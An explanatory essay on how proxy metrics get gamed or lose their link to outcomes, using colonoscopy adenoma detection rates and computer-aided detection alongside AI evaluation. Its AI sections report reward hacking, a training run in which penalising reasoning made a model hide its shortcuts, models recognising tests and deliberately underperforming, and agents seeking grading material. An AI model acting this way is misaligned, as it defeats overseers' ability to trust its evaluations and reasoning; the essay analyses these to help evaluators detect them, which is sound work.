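The Philippine Star's *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording* (2012) describes a similar experiment with video recorders. An expert scored 98 recordings of colonoscopies by seven doctors, without knowing whether the doctors had been aware of the recording. Once the doctors knew they were being recorded, average quality rose from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time they spent actively searching from 4.9 to 7.3 minutes. Rex, who took part in the study, concludes that doctors generally know how to examine a bowel properly but may not do it unless they are monitored. The experiment did not measure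 adenomas or whether the improvement lasted.

A Montreal study gives some reason to doubt how much patients gain. *Measuring the observer (Hawthorne) effect on adenoma detection rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) compared 327 examinations that a research assistant filmed and documented with 360 that the same four doctors had performed unobserved a year earlier. The ADR was 39.4% with the observer and 28.3% without, but the rise was statistically clear for only one of the four doctors. The rate for advanced adenomas hardly differed (5.8% against 5.0%), and the typical growth was smaller with the observer present (3 millimetres instead of 4).

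A doctor who searches harder under observation isn't cheating, and the patients examined that day may well benefit, but the result shouldn't be treated as typical. If the Swiss hospital had assessed its doctors only during announced inspections, it would have reported an ADR of 36%, while the rate for most of its patients was 21%. Recording every examination would avoid this, and Rex notes that the technology exists but few clinics use it.

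### Choosing the reason afterwards

Until recently, the US version of the ADR counted only screening examinations. Many patients qualify for screening but also have a symptom, such as bleeding, so a doctor can justify recording either one as the reason for the examination. Rex calls it "indication gaming" when the doctor chooses the reason after seeing whether there was an adenoma.

Suppose a doctor examines 200 patients, 40 of whom have both reasons, and finds adenomas in 30% of each group. Recording all 200 as screening gives an ADR of 60 / 200, or 30%. If the doctor records the 40 as screening only when they turn out to have an adenoma, 12 of them stay in the count and 28 drop out:

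60 / (200 − 28) ≈ 35%.

The doctor has gained five points without finding anything more.

In a test of relabelling, one expert raised his apparent screening adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 48.4% to 55.1%. This shows that relabelling can add several percentage points even when a doctor's rate is already very high. It doesn't show how many doctors relabel, because the expert was trying to corrupt the measure.

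### Counting every examination

The simplest fix is to count all examinations, whatever their recorded reason, so that doctors gain nothing by changing it. In a comparison of 15 doctors, this version of the adenoma detection rate (ADR) differed from the narrower one by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and switching to it moved only one doctor across the recommended minimum.

The wider measure still had to predict cancer. *Time to Simplify ADR Calculation for Colonoscopy Quality Reporting* (Lee, 2023) summarises a study, which Lee co-authored, of 1,046,916 patients and 487 doctors in four American health systems. The study compared patients whose doctors had a detection rate of 45% or above in the calendar year before the examination with patients whose doctors had a rate below 25%.

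| Measure | Median among doctors | Hazard ratio for post-colonoscopy cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening ADR | 29.7% | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.59) |
| All-examination ADR | 36.3% | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.55) |

The two measures predicted cancer about equally well, and the broader measure had the narrower confidence interval. Anderson found something similar in more than 32,500 New Hampshire patients, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric*. The US minimum of 35% now applies to all examinations in patients aged 45 or over. Lee's health system has also switched to the broader measure, so its staff no longer have to establish the reason for each examination.

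The new measure is harder to compare with the old one than its name suggests. A doctor at the median gained 6.6 points from the change of definition alone, so 35% on the new measure is a lower bar than 35% on the old one. The rate also now depends on the mix of patients. In Lee's data the median was 48.6% for surveillance examinations, in patients with earlier growths, and 37.1% for diagnostic ones. Suppose a doctor's rates match those medians. With 70% screening, 15% surveillance and 15% diagnostic examinations, the overall ADR is

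0.70 × 29.7 + 0.15 × 48.6 + 0.15 × 37.1 ≈ 33.6%.

If surveillance grows to 35% of the total and screening shrinks to 50%, the ADR becomes 37.4%, and the doctor passes the minimum without any change in skill.

A measure that rewards repeat examinations could also tempt doctors to call patients back too soon. Checking whether doctors recommend the right interval before the next examination would help detect this. Rex describes that check as an accepted quality indicator that clinics seldom evaluate. Nobody appears to have shown that doctors exploit this route, and it would take them more effort than changing a label. The repair was therefore good, but Lee points out that researchers still need to test whether patients do better when a doctor's all-examination ADR rises.

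### Leaving examinations out

Anyone calculating an ADR also has to decide which examinations to exclude. Marcondes, Dean and colleagues (2015) collected the exclusion rules from 30 studies and applied each set to the same 20,040 examinations by 11 doctors. The rules removed between none and 92.2% of the examinations. The average ADR was 39.1% with no exclusions, and the rules changed it by between −5.5 and +3.0 points, giving a range of about 34% to 42%. The present US minimum falls within that range.

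The doctors' ranking stayed stable because each rule affected them all about equally. Exclusions therefore matter most when someone compares a rate with a fixed threshold or another hospital's figure. The stable ranking also depends on everyone following the same rule. A doctor who decides case by case has more freedom, especially where the rule calls for judgement. A badly cleaned bowel is a common reason for exclusion, and *Rates of Suboptimal Preparation for Colonoscopy Differ Markedly Between Providers* (2014) notes that doctors grade cleanliness by different standards. A doctor who found adenomas in 50 of 200 patients has an ADR of 25%. By grading the bowel as badly prepared in 34 of the examinations that found no adenomas, the doctor could report 50 out of 166, or 30%.

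Exclusions can distort a rate even when nobody stands to gain. *Prevalence of 'one and done' in adenoma detection rates* (Fedewa, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) left out 3,640 New Hampshire patients because the pathologist's report was missing. All of them had had a growth removed, so they were more likely than average to have an adenoma. If half of them did, including them would have raised the overall rate from about 23% to 26–27%.

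### Stopping after one adenoma

Doctors call it "one and done" when a colleague stops searching carefully after the first adenoma, because finding more doesn't raise the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Fedewa and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25,324 screening examinations by 69 doctors. They paired the ADR with ADR-plus, the average number of adenomas in examinations that found any. A doctor fitted the pattern if their ADR was at least 20% but their ADR-plus was below 1.5.

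Only five of the 69 doctors fit the pattern, and all had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) below 25%. Fedewa and colleagues report this as 7.2% of all the doctors, but a doctor with an ADR below the 20% target can't fit the pattern. The published quartiles imply that between about 35 and 52 doctors met the target, so the five made up between 10% and 14% of those who did.

That is still a small minority, and some of the five may not have stopped early. Their patients may have had fewer adenomas, or chance may have put them just under the cut-off, which was the average for the whole group. Fedewa and colleagues acknowledge that no validated measure of the practice exists.

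The only case that Rex accepts as a clear instance comes from *Adenoma detection rate is necessary but insufficient for distinguishing high versus low* (2012), a study of 3,318 American veterans. Doctors at a teaching hospital had an ADR of 28.8%, compared with 25.7% for doctors at three other sites, a gap that could be due to chance. But the teaching hospital's doctors found 23.5% more adenomas in total and 28.7% more advanced ones, so the ADR did not reflect most of the difference between the two groups.

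Even this is poor evidence that doctors game the ADR. Rex points out that these doctors did not know anyone was measuring it. He thinks the more likely cause is the US payment system, which generally pays a doctor only for the first polyp removed. NEJM Clinician also mentions the flat fee as a possible explanation. The study found that the sites also differed clearly in patterns other than "one and done". At the teaching hospital, 57% of doctors did well on both the ADR and ADR-plus, and none did badly on both. At the other sites, only 8% did well on both and 42% did badly on both. If payment was the cause, a hospital that replaced the ADR to stop "one and done" would have left the cause in place.

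### The same routes in AI testing

An AI developer can choose the denominator much as a doctor can. Suppose the companion-chatbot company runs 1,000 simulated conversations and the grader fails 50, for a score of 95%. An employee reads the 50 failures and removes 30 because the simulated user seemed unrealistic, which raises the score to 950 out of 970, or 97.9%. Some of those 30 conversations may have been unrealistic, but so may many of the 950 that passed, which nobody read. The company should write its exclusion rules before grading and apply them to passes and failures alike.

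If a safety test applies only to "companion" products, a company could also game it by relabelling its chatbot as a productivity assistant after seeing the results. One safeguard would be to test every chatbot that people use for companionship, whatever the company calls it.

An auditor scored on the share of models in which it finds at least one fault may stop looking after the first. A contract that pays a flat fee for any serious finding would have the same effect. *AuditBench* planted only one fault in each model, so it can't show whether auditors do this. A company could test for it by planting two faults in some copies of a model. If an auditor finds 80% of single faults, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the other, it should find both in about 64% of the copies with two, or about 13 of 20. If it finds both in only four, either it is stopping early or one fault is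 making the other harder to find.

AI models can be trained directly on the score, which has no close counterpart in colonoscopy. A doctor who receives a poor report still has to decide what to change, whereas training automatically adjusts the model towards whatever the grader rewards, including replies that satisfy the grader without being better for users. This can happen even if everyone at the company wants an honest score. AI agents have also tried to get access to grading material during tests, so it is important to decide who holds that material.

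### A penalty that hid the problem

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers can sometimes detect this by reading its written reasoning, where the model may openly discuss the shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

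During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In the table, the starting level is 100, and those features are used as a count of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
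| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Shortcuts in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model took more shortcuts than before, and the number that a person reading its reasoning would miss roughly quadrupled. Anyone who tracked only the words would have reported a large improvement. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, so most of the drop in wording presumably came from the model writing less about each one.

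Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

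In this case, the words became a worse guide to the shortcuts as the penalty took effect, whereas the extra adenomas found under observation are at least real. A company could make the same mistake by penalising a companion chatbot for phrases such as "you don't need them". The chatbot might learn to discourage friendships by changing the subject whenever a user mentioned a friend.

### Tests that the model recognises

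A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test, as the Swiss doctors did when they knew about the stopwatch. It may also deliberately do worse, for example by hiding its knowledge of dangerous chemistry, which would make it look safer than it is. Google's report covers both problems under "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", in its assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

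Test recognition can make a score badly wrong. Suppose the companion chatbot discourages friendships in 2% of ordinary conversations but only 0.2% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 70% of tests. The company will measure

0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.74%,

little more than a third of the true rate.

Evaluators can check whether a model recognises a test by searching its reasoning for remarks that the conversation seems artificial. Many such remarks make the test suspect, but their absence is weaker evidence, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could leave such remarks out, and the CoTControl benchmark measures that control. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on CoTControl than any current model, but nobody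 knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist.

A high score on CoTControl shows that a model can control its reasoning when asked, which makes a clean transcript less reassuring but doesn't show that the model conceals anything in practice. Penalising a model for writing that it is being tested would probably make matters worse, for the same reason that penalising talk of shortcuts did.

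### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The history of the adenoma detection rate (ADR) doesn't support the absolute form of Goodhart's law, in which every target fails. Rex reports that, after 16 years of targets, rates in large US registries had climbed to 39% by 2018. If doctors had achieved the rise mainly by gaming, the ADR's link with cancer should have weakened, yet it was as strong in the second Kaiser study as in the first. The ADR was partly protected from gaming because a pathologist has to confirm every adenoma and feedback seems to make some doctors search better. Goodhart's law is better treated as a reason to keep checking a proxy.

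A proxy can also lose its link with the true outcome when nobody intends to game it. This broader problem is called decoupling. Besides gaming, its two common causes are selection and drift.

Selection occurs when someone tries many options and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of its chatbot, all of which would score 95% in the long run, and tests each on 1,000 conversations. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

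95 + 1.87 × 0.69 ≈ 96.3%.

The company would announce a nonexistent improvement of more than a percentage point, even if everyone involved were honest. When the company tests the winning version on new conversations, its score should fall back to about 95%.

Choosing the version with the highest score can do more lasting damage when the score rewards the wrong quality. If colder versions do better on the graded conversations, the top scorer will usually be a cold one, and it will still score well on new conversations. Only a different kind of measure, such as the share of distressed users who get a supportive reply, would reveal the mistake.

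Drift is a change in the people, the product or the equipment that alters what a given score means. It happened when the doctor's surveillance patients rose from 15% to 35% of the total, and it could happen when a clinic installs computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected growths on the screen. A chatbot's dependence score could fall because a marketing campaign brought in sociable new users. The company can check for this by recalculating the new score with the old mix of users. If 10% of isolated users and 4% of others are dependent, and isolated users fall from half of all users to a quarter, the score drops from 7% to 5.5%. With the old mix, it would still be 7%.

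Distinguishing these causes matters because the remedies differ. Taking a new sample of conversations corrects for lucky selection, and adjusting for the mix of users corrects for one kind of drift, but neither will stop an employee from deleting failures. Accusing staff of cheating when the cause is drift would also be unfair and give them a reason to hide problems.

### Pairing metrics and testing without notice

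The easiest check is to track two metrics that gaming would cause to diverge. ADR-plus revealed a difference between hospitals that barely showed up in the ADR. In the Google run, the words in the reasoning and the features of the solutions moved in opposite directions. The two metrics should come from different sources.

A divergence between two metrics is a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent explanation. For example, a doctor's ADR could rise while ADR-plus stays flat because younger patients, who tend to have fewer adenomas each, have replaced older ones. Agreement between two metrics doesn't rule out gaming either, because the same trick can improve both.

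The hidden stopwatch is a good model for an unannounced test because Vavricka and colleagues measured the same doctors doing the same work in both periods, and changed only whether the doctors knew they were being measured. The company could do the same with a chatbot by comparing its standard test with conversations that copy the spelling, length and wandering topics of real ones. It could also have the chatbot answer messages from real conversations, if the users agree. With 2,000 conversations of each kind, rates of 0.7% and 2% would differ by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.7. That would be enough to conclude that the standard test is too favourable.

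The disguised conversations have to cover the same topics in the same proportions as the undisguised ones, or the company may mistake a harder test for a more accurate one. They will also stop working if developers train later models on them. Unannounced tests of the company are also useful. An outside body could buy ordinary access to the chatbot and test the public version, which might differ from the one the company submitted for review.

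### Bunching at a threshold

When meeting a target has consequences, investigators can look for too many results just above it and too few just below. Suppose 60 doctors have adenoma detection rates within two points of a 35% minimum. If nothing unusual is going on, about 30 should fall on each side. If 46 are just above and 14 just below, the count above is about four standard deviations higher than expected, far more than chance would normally produce.

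Real improvement shouldn't produce a sharp edge at the minimum, even if doctors who were slightly below it worked harder and passed it. Over 200 examinations, a doctor whose true ADR is exactly 35% will have a measured rate anywhere from about 28% to 42%, and it will be below 35% about half the time. So if every struggling doctor improved to exactly 35%, their measured rates would still fall on both sides of it. A sharp edge suggests that doctors adjusted the count after they knew the result, by relabelling or excluding a few examinations. They could also have kept a running tally and chosen when to stop counting.

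AI has too few models for this check to work on one company's releases, though a regulator could apply it to hundreds of products that face the same threshold. Within a company, the nearest equivalent is repeating a test until the model passes. Suppose the minimum is 95% and the chatbot's true score is 94%. On 1,000 conversations it has about a 10% chance of passing. If the company runs the test ten times with new conversations and reports the best result, the chance is

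1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The published score would look ordinary. Only a log of every run, including failed and cancelled ones, would show that the model had failed before achieving that score.

### Recalculating from the raw records

An outside analyst who has the original records can repeat the calculation without relying on anyone's summary. For the ADR, those records are the appointment bookings, the doctors' reports and the pathologists' results. If the booking gives bleeding as the reason and the final report says screening, the analyst can count how often the reason changed and whether it changed more often when the doctor found an adenoma. A few changes are normal, but that pattern would be hard to explain innocently.

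The analyst should also try several reasonable exclusion rules, as Marcondes and colleagues did. Suppose the company reports a graded-conversation score of 95%. If six other rules give scores between 94% and 96%, the choice of rule hardly matters. If they give scores between 88% and 95%, the company has reported the most flattering figure, whether or not it meant to.

An analyst can recalculate the metric only if the company keeps every simulated conversation, the grader's verdict, the exact versions of the chatbot and the grader, and the time and reason for each exclusion. The company should also record the rules somewhere it can't later edit them. Recalculation can't reveal whether the model recognised a test, because the raw records will contain the same good behaviour as the summary. It also can't recover conversations the company never saved, so the analyst should check the number of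 stored conversations against an independent record, such as the computing bill.

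## When a new tool raises the score: computer-aided detection in colonoscopy

A score can become a worse guide to harm as it rises, even if nobody relabels a case or deletes a failure. This may be happening in colonoscopy with computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors who use it find real adenomas, pathologists confirm them, and the adenoma detection rate (ADR) goes up. Nobody yet knows whether fewer of those patients go on to develop cancer.

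### Why the software might weaken the link

The software analyses the camera's picture as the doctor withdraws the colonoscope, and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. EndoMind, a German system, typically does so within 130 milliseconds of the polyp coming into view, according to heise's *Colonoscopy study*. But the software can mark only what the camera shows, so it will miss a polyp behind a fold if the doctor doesn't look there.

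Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that using CADe may break the link between the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and cancer. They think the ADR probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully the endoscopist searches, whereas CADe mainly adds very small adenomas that were already in view, and the value of finding those is unclear.

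Suppose two doctors both have an ADR of 40%. Doctor A gets there by searching carefully. Doctor B searches like a doctor with an ADR of 32% and gains the other eight points from CADe. In the Kaiser records, which predate these tools, each point went with a 3% lower risk of cancer, so a doctor at 40% would have

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

times the risk of a doctor at 32%. If Doctor B's extra eight points give no protection, Doctor B's patients run about 1.28 times the risk of Doctor A's. If the extra adenomas matter as much as any others, the risks are equal. The two doctors' ADRs would look the same in either case.

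A good argument on the other side is that an adenoma the doctor overlooks while it is in view is still missed, and it may have ten years to grow before the next examination. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (Ahmed, Le Breton and Berzin, 2026) cites a trial of repeat colonoscopies in which CADe halved the share of growths that doctors missed.

### How much the ADR rises

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. The ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without, a ratio of 1.21. *Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colonoscopy and Colorectal Cancer Prevention* (2026), an editorial, puts the pooled ratio at about 1.24.

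Doctors in these trials knew when the software was on, and results in ordinary practice have been less consistent. Zhou's clinic at Stanford tried CADe for three months and did not keep it. The clinic's ADR was 40.1% with the system and 41.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The largest study in ordinary practice is more favourable. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which supplied CADe devices to randomly selected hospitals and clinics.

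| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 sites with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| 97 sites without | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

The two changes differ by 4.9 points. Because the Veterans Health Administration chose the sites at random, better equipment or changing patients elsewhere in the system can't easily explain the difference. The gain was similar for doctors who started with low and high rates. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that Dominitz had expected doctors with low rates to benefit more, but even those who started above 65% improved.

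A German trial found no clear gain. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, randomly assigned 914 patients of ten experienced doctors to colonoscopy with or without the detection tool EndoMind. The ADR was 34.5% with EndoMind and 32.9% without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.5 points lower with EndoMind to 7.7 points higher, so the result is compatible with both the Veterans result and no effect. Lux and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of nine points, and estimate that detecting the difference they saw would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

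CADe therefore probably raises the ADR in ordinary practice, by less than in the early trials but enough to change who meets a target. Of the Veterans doctors who started below 40%, 55% of those with CADe later reached 40%, compared with 20% of those without. Yet the study found no difference in withdrawal time or detection of sessile serrated lesions. If the doctors had started to search more thoroughly, at least one of these would probably have risen too.

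### Are the extra growths dangerous?

We can't answer this from the Veterans study, because its records did not include the size of the growths or whether they were advanced. The trials that did record this had mixed results. In 22 of the trials that Zhou describes, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without. The pooled ratio was 1.16, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.32. But Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 21 trials in which CADe increased the number of tiny adenomas but not of advanced ones.

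In the German trial, doctors found almost the same number of adenomas with CADe (261) as without it (264), but more of those found with CADe were smaller than 6 millimetres (193 compared with 162). They also found fewer advanced adenomas with CADe (29 compared with 41). *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a trial of 1,373 people in which doctors found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients with CADe and 7.6% without. Chance could explain the difference in either trial, and the pooled evidence points to a small gain in advanced adenomas found with CADe.

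The most serious criticism of CADe comes from Henry and East's reading of a Japanese study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Henry and East noticed that doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers without the software. They suggest that CADe distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues gave the counts in their *Reply to Henry and East*.

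| Growths found | With CADe | Without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas (the most abnormal kind) | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

The counts, 72 and 79, differ much less than the percentages, 3.0% and 4.6%. Both groups had 2,356 patients, but 72 is 3.0% of about 2,400, and 79 is 4.6% of about 1,720. The percentages are therefore probably shares of all the growths found, not of patients. If so, finding more tiny growths lowers the percentage even when the doctor finds every dangerous one.

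The two groups had nearly the same number of high-grade adenomas per patient. The gap in cancers, 16 to 31, is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. But Okumura and colleagues point out that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, which a doctor should see without the software. They think it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching did not capture. They also suggest that using CADe may have made the doctors better at working without it, which could explain equal results in the two groups but would hardly explain better results without the software.

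Okumura and colleagues make the stronger case on distraction, but they agree with Henry and East that nobody has shown that CADe reduces later cancers. For now, a one-point rise in ADR from CADe probably helps patients, but less than a one-point rise from searching more carefully.

### The first figures on later cancers

At a conference in May 2026, Butt and colleagues presented results that seemed to supply the missing evidence. They used TriNetX, a network of US health records, to compare about 1.6 million patients who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019 with the same number who had one in 2022–2025. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* reports that 0.21% of the earlier group and 0.11% of the later group were diagnosed with cancer 6 to 36 months after the procedure.

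The comparison can't isolate the effect of CADe, because the researchers grouped patients by date. Some patients in the later group had a colonoscopy without CADe, and the study did not separate them out. Butt acknowledges that quality programmes, the rules for follow-up examinations and much else also changed between the two periods, and describes the result as an association in time, not proof of a cause. HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) nevertheless quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI use was associated with "nearly 50% lower interval CRC".

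Unequal follow-up could produce much of the difference on its own. A patient examined in mid-2025 could not have completed 36 months by the time of the conference, and neither news report gives the follow-up in each group. Suppose the later colonoscopies were spread evenly over the 48 months from January 2022, and the records ended in December 2025. Patients from the first 12 months would have the full 30 months in which a cancer could count. Those from the next 30 months would have 15 on average, and those from the last six months would have none. The average is

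(12 × 30 + 30 × 15 + 6 × 0) / 48 ≈ 16.9 months,

or 56% of the full period. If cancers appeared at a steady rate and nothing else had changed, the earlier figure of 0.21% would fall to about 0.12%, almost exactly what the study found. The researchers may have corrected for this, but until they publish the follow-up times, the result is very weak evidence that CADe prevents cancer.

The adenoma figures are another reason for doubt. The records showed adenomas in 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones, but doctors normally find them in a quarter to a half of patients. The records evidently omitted most adenomas, so the apparent doubling may only mean that clinics recorded them better.

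### What doctors find at the next examination

A study of later growths can give results sooner than a study of cancers. Lui, Ko and colleagues (2025) looked at patients in one Hong Kong hospital who had high-risk growths removed and returned for a second examination about 28 months later (*Surveillance findings in high-risk patients after baseline computer-assisted detection colonoscopy*). None of the second examinations used CADe. Doctors found an advanced adenoma in 6 of the 54 patients (11.1%) whose first examination had used CADe, and in 26 of 108 similar patients (24.1%) whose first examination had not.

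This is the best direct sign that CADe has a lasting benefit, because it concerns growths closer to cancer than the tiny adenomas behind the rise in ADR. But the study is very small, and three more cases in the CADe group would have raised that group's rate to 16.7%.

Lui and colleagues matched patients who had similar numbers of growths at the first examination, which creates a further problem. If CADe finds a larger share of the growths present, a patient with three adenomas found with CADe probably had fewer to begin with than a patient with three found without it. The CADe patients might then have had fewer later growths even if the software had not helped them. A trial that randomly assigned patients to a first examination with or without CADe, and followed all of them, would avoid this.

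### Do doctors lose skill?

CADe might also make doctors worse at searching without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations without CADe in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

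| | ADR | Examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Before CADe arrived | 28.4% | 795 |
| Afterwards, software off | 22.4% | 648 |
| Afterwards, software on | 25.3% | 734 |

The fall of six points with the software off is unlikely to be chance, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. Zhou mentions an eye-movement study that fits this idea, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when CADe was on.

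But the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. For more than a third of the patients examined without CADe, the researchers did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination, so they could not fully adjust for such a change.

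The figure for days with the software on strengthens this doubt. If CADe multiplied detection by its usual 1.21, the same doctors with no loss of skill would have found adenomas in about

25.3 / 1.21 ≈ 21%

of the later patients without it, close to the 22.4% they did find. On that reading, the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Skill loss remains possible, since doctors who had become less attentive might also have done worse with the software on. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, which is hard to square with a serious decline in searching.

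Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' performance in unassisted examinations over three years, and doctors who started with an ADR of at least 25% improved. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, notes that the study covered only one hospital and that some of the study's authors had developed the software. Three years of extra practice could also have hidden a loss of skill.

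*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used CADe, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than the ADR.

| | Before | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
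| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly worse after the removal than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely. The less experienced doctors may have improved simply through practice, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

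Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor might search less carefully during the months of switching and recover afterwards. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry, especially for trainees who have never worked without CADe, but nobody has established that it happens.

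Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that if doctors who have used CADe get worse without it, trials comparing colonoscopy with and without CADe will exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, the software appeared to add 2.9 points to the detection rate compared with the days it was off, but the rate with it on was still 3.1 points lower than before its introduction. This effect can't explain the Veterans result, because the doctors at the comparison sites did not have the devices.

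### Why official advice differs

The British Medical Journal's 2025 guideline recommends against routine use of CADe, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline makes no recommendation because, according to Zhou, the evidence on cancer and deaths is very uncertain. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommends CADe, as Lux and colleagues note. The Veterans Health Administration decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, based on its ADR results and a survey of its doctors.

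These bodies disagree mainly about how much weight to give the proxy, and forecasts of CADe's benefit also depend on that weight. Ahmed and colleagues describe one model in which CADe saved the US health system $290 million a year, partly by preventing cancers. In another, which followed people aged 60 to 69 for ten years, CADe did not significantly change the number of cancers but led to more follow-up examinations.

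*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* lists ACCEPT, the trial to which the four Polish centres belong, among the studies that could show whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) also mentions a large, ongoing European trial of cancer outcomes.

Such a trial has to be very large. Suppose the old link held, so that a gain of 4.9 points cut the rate of interval cancer by 14%, from the 7.7 per 10,000 person-years in the first Kaiser study to 6.6. An 80% chance of detecting that would take about

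(1.96 + 0.84)² × (7.7 + 6.6) × 10⁻⁴ / (1.1 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 930,000

person-years in each group, or 93,000 patients followed for ten years. If CADe's extra points are worth only half as much, the trial would need roughly four times as many.

### When to validate a proxy again

The record of computer-aided detection (CADe) supports the general rule that a validated proxy should be validated again when the means of raising it changes. Researchers established the link between the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and cancer before software could raise the rate, and a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria is valid only for the treatments compared.

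A rising score isn't enough to require a new study, since the ADR remained linked to cancer while ADRs rose for years in the US. The case for checking the link again is strongest when a new method can raise the score in fewer steps than the old one. Feedback could raise doctors' ADRs only by changing how they searched, whereas CADe can raise the ADR of a doctor who searches exactly as before.

The most direct check is to compare cancer rates among patients whose doctors have the same ADR but differ in whether they use CADe. If the rate is higher among patients of CADe users, the same ADR no longer indicates the same cancer risk for both groups. Researchers can make this comparison only if someone records whether the software was on during each examination, which neither the Veterans study nor the TriNetX comparison could establish.

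Clinics can act before cancers appear by reporting two ADRs for each doctor, one with CADe and one without. The rate without CADe is closer to what the Kaiser and Polish researchers validated, and a fall in it would be an early sign of skill loss. Calafiore describes an editorial that raises the concern that trainees may come to depend on CADe, hiding their poor skills until it is taken away. Measuring their ADR without CADe would reveal the problem sooner. Clinics can also track advanced adenomas, but these are less common, so the figures would be less precise.

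### Filters and training that raise a safety score

An AI developer can honestly improve a safety score in a way that stops the score from predicting harm. Suppose the companion-chatbot company once redesigned its chatbot's personality to be less clingy. The graded-conversation score rose from 90% to 95%, and the share of dependent users fell from 8% to 5%. A later model again scores 90%. The company adds a filter that replaces any reply likely to encourage dependence, and the score returns to 95%.

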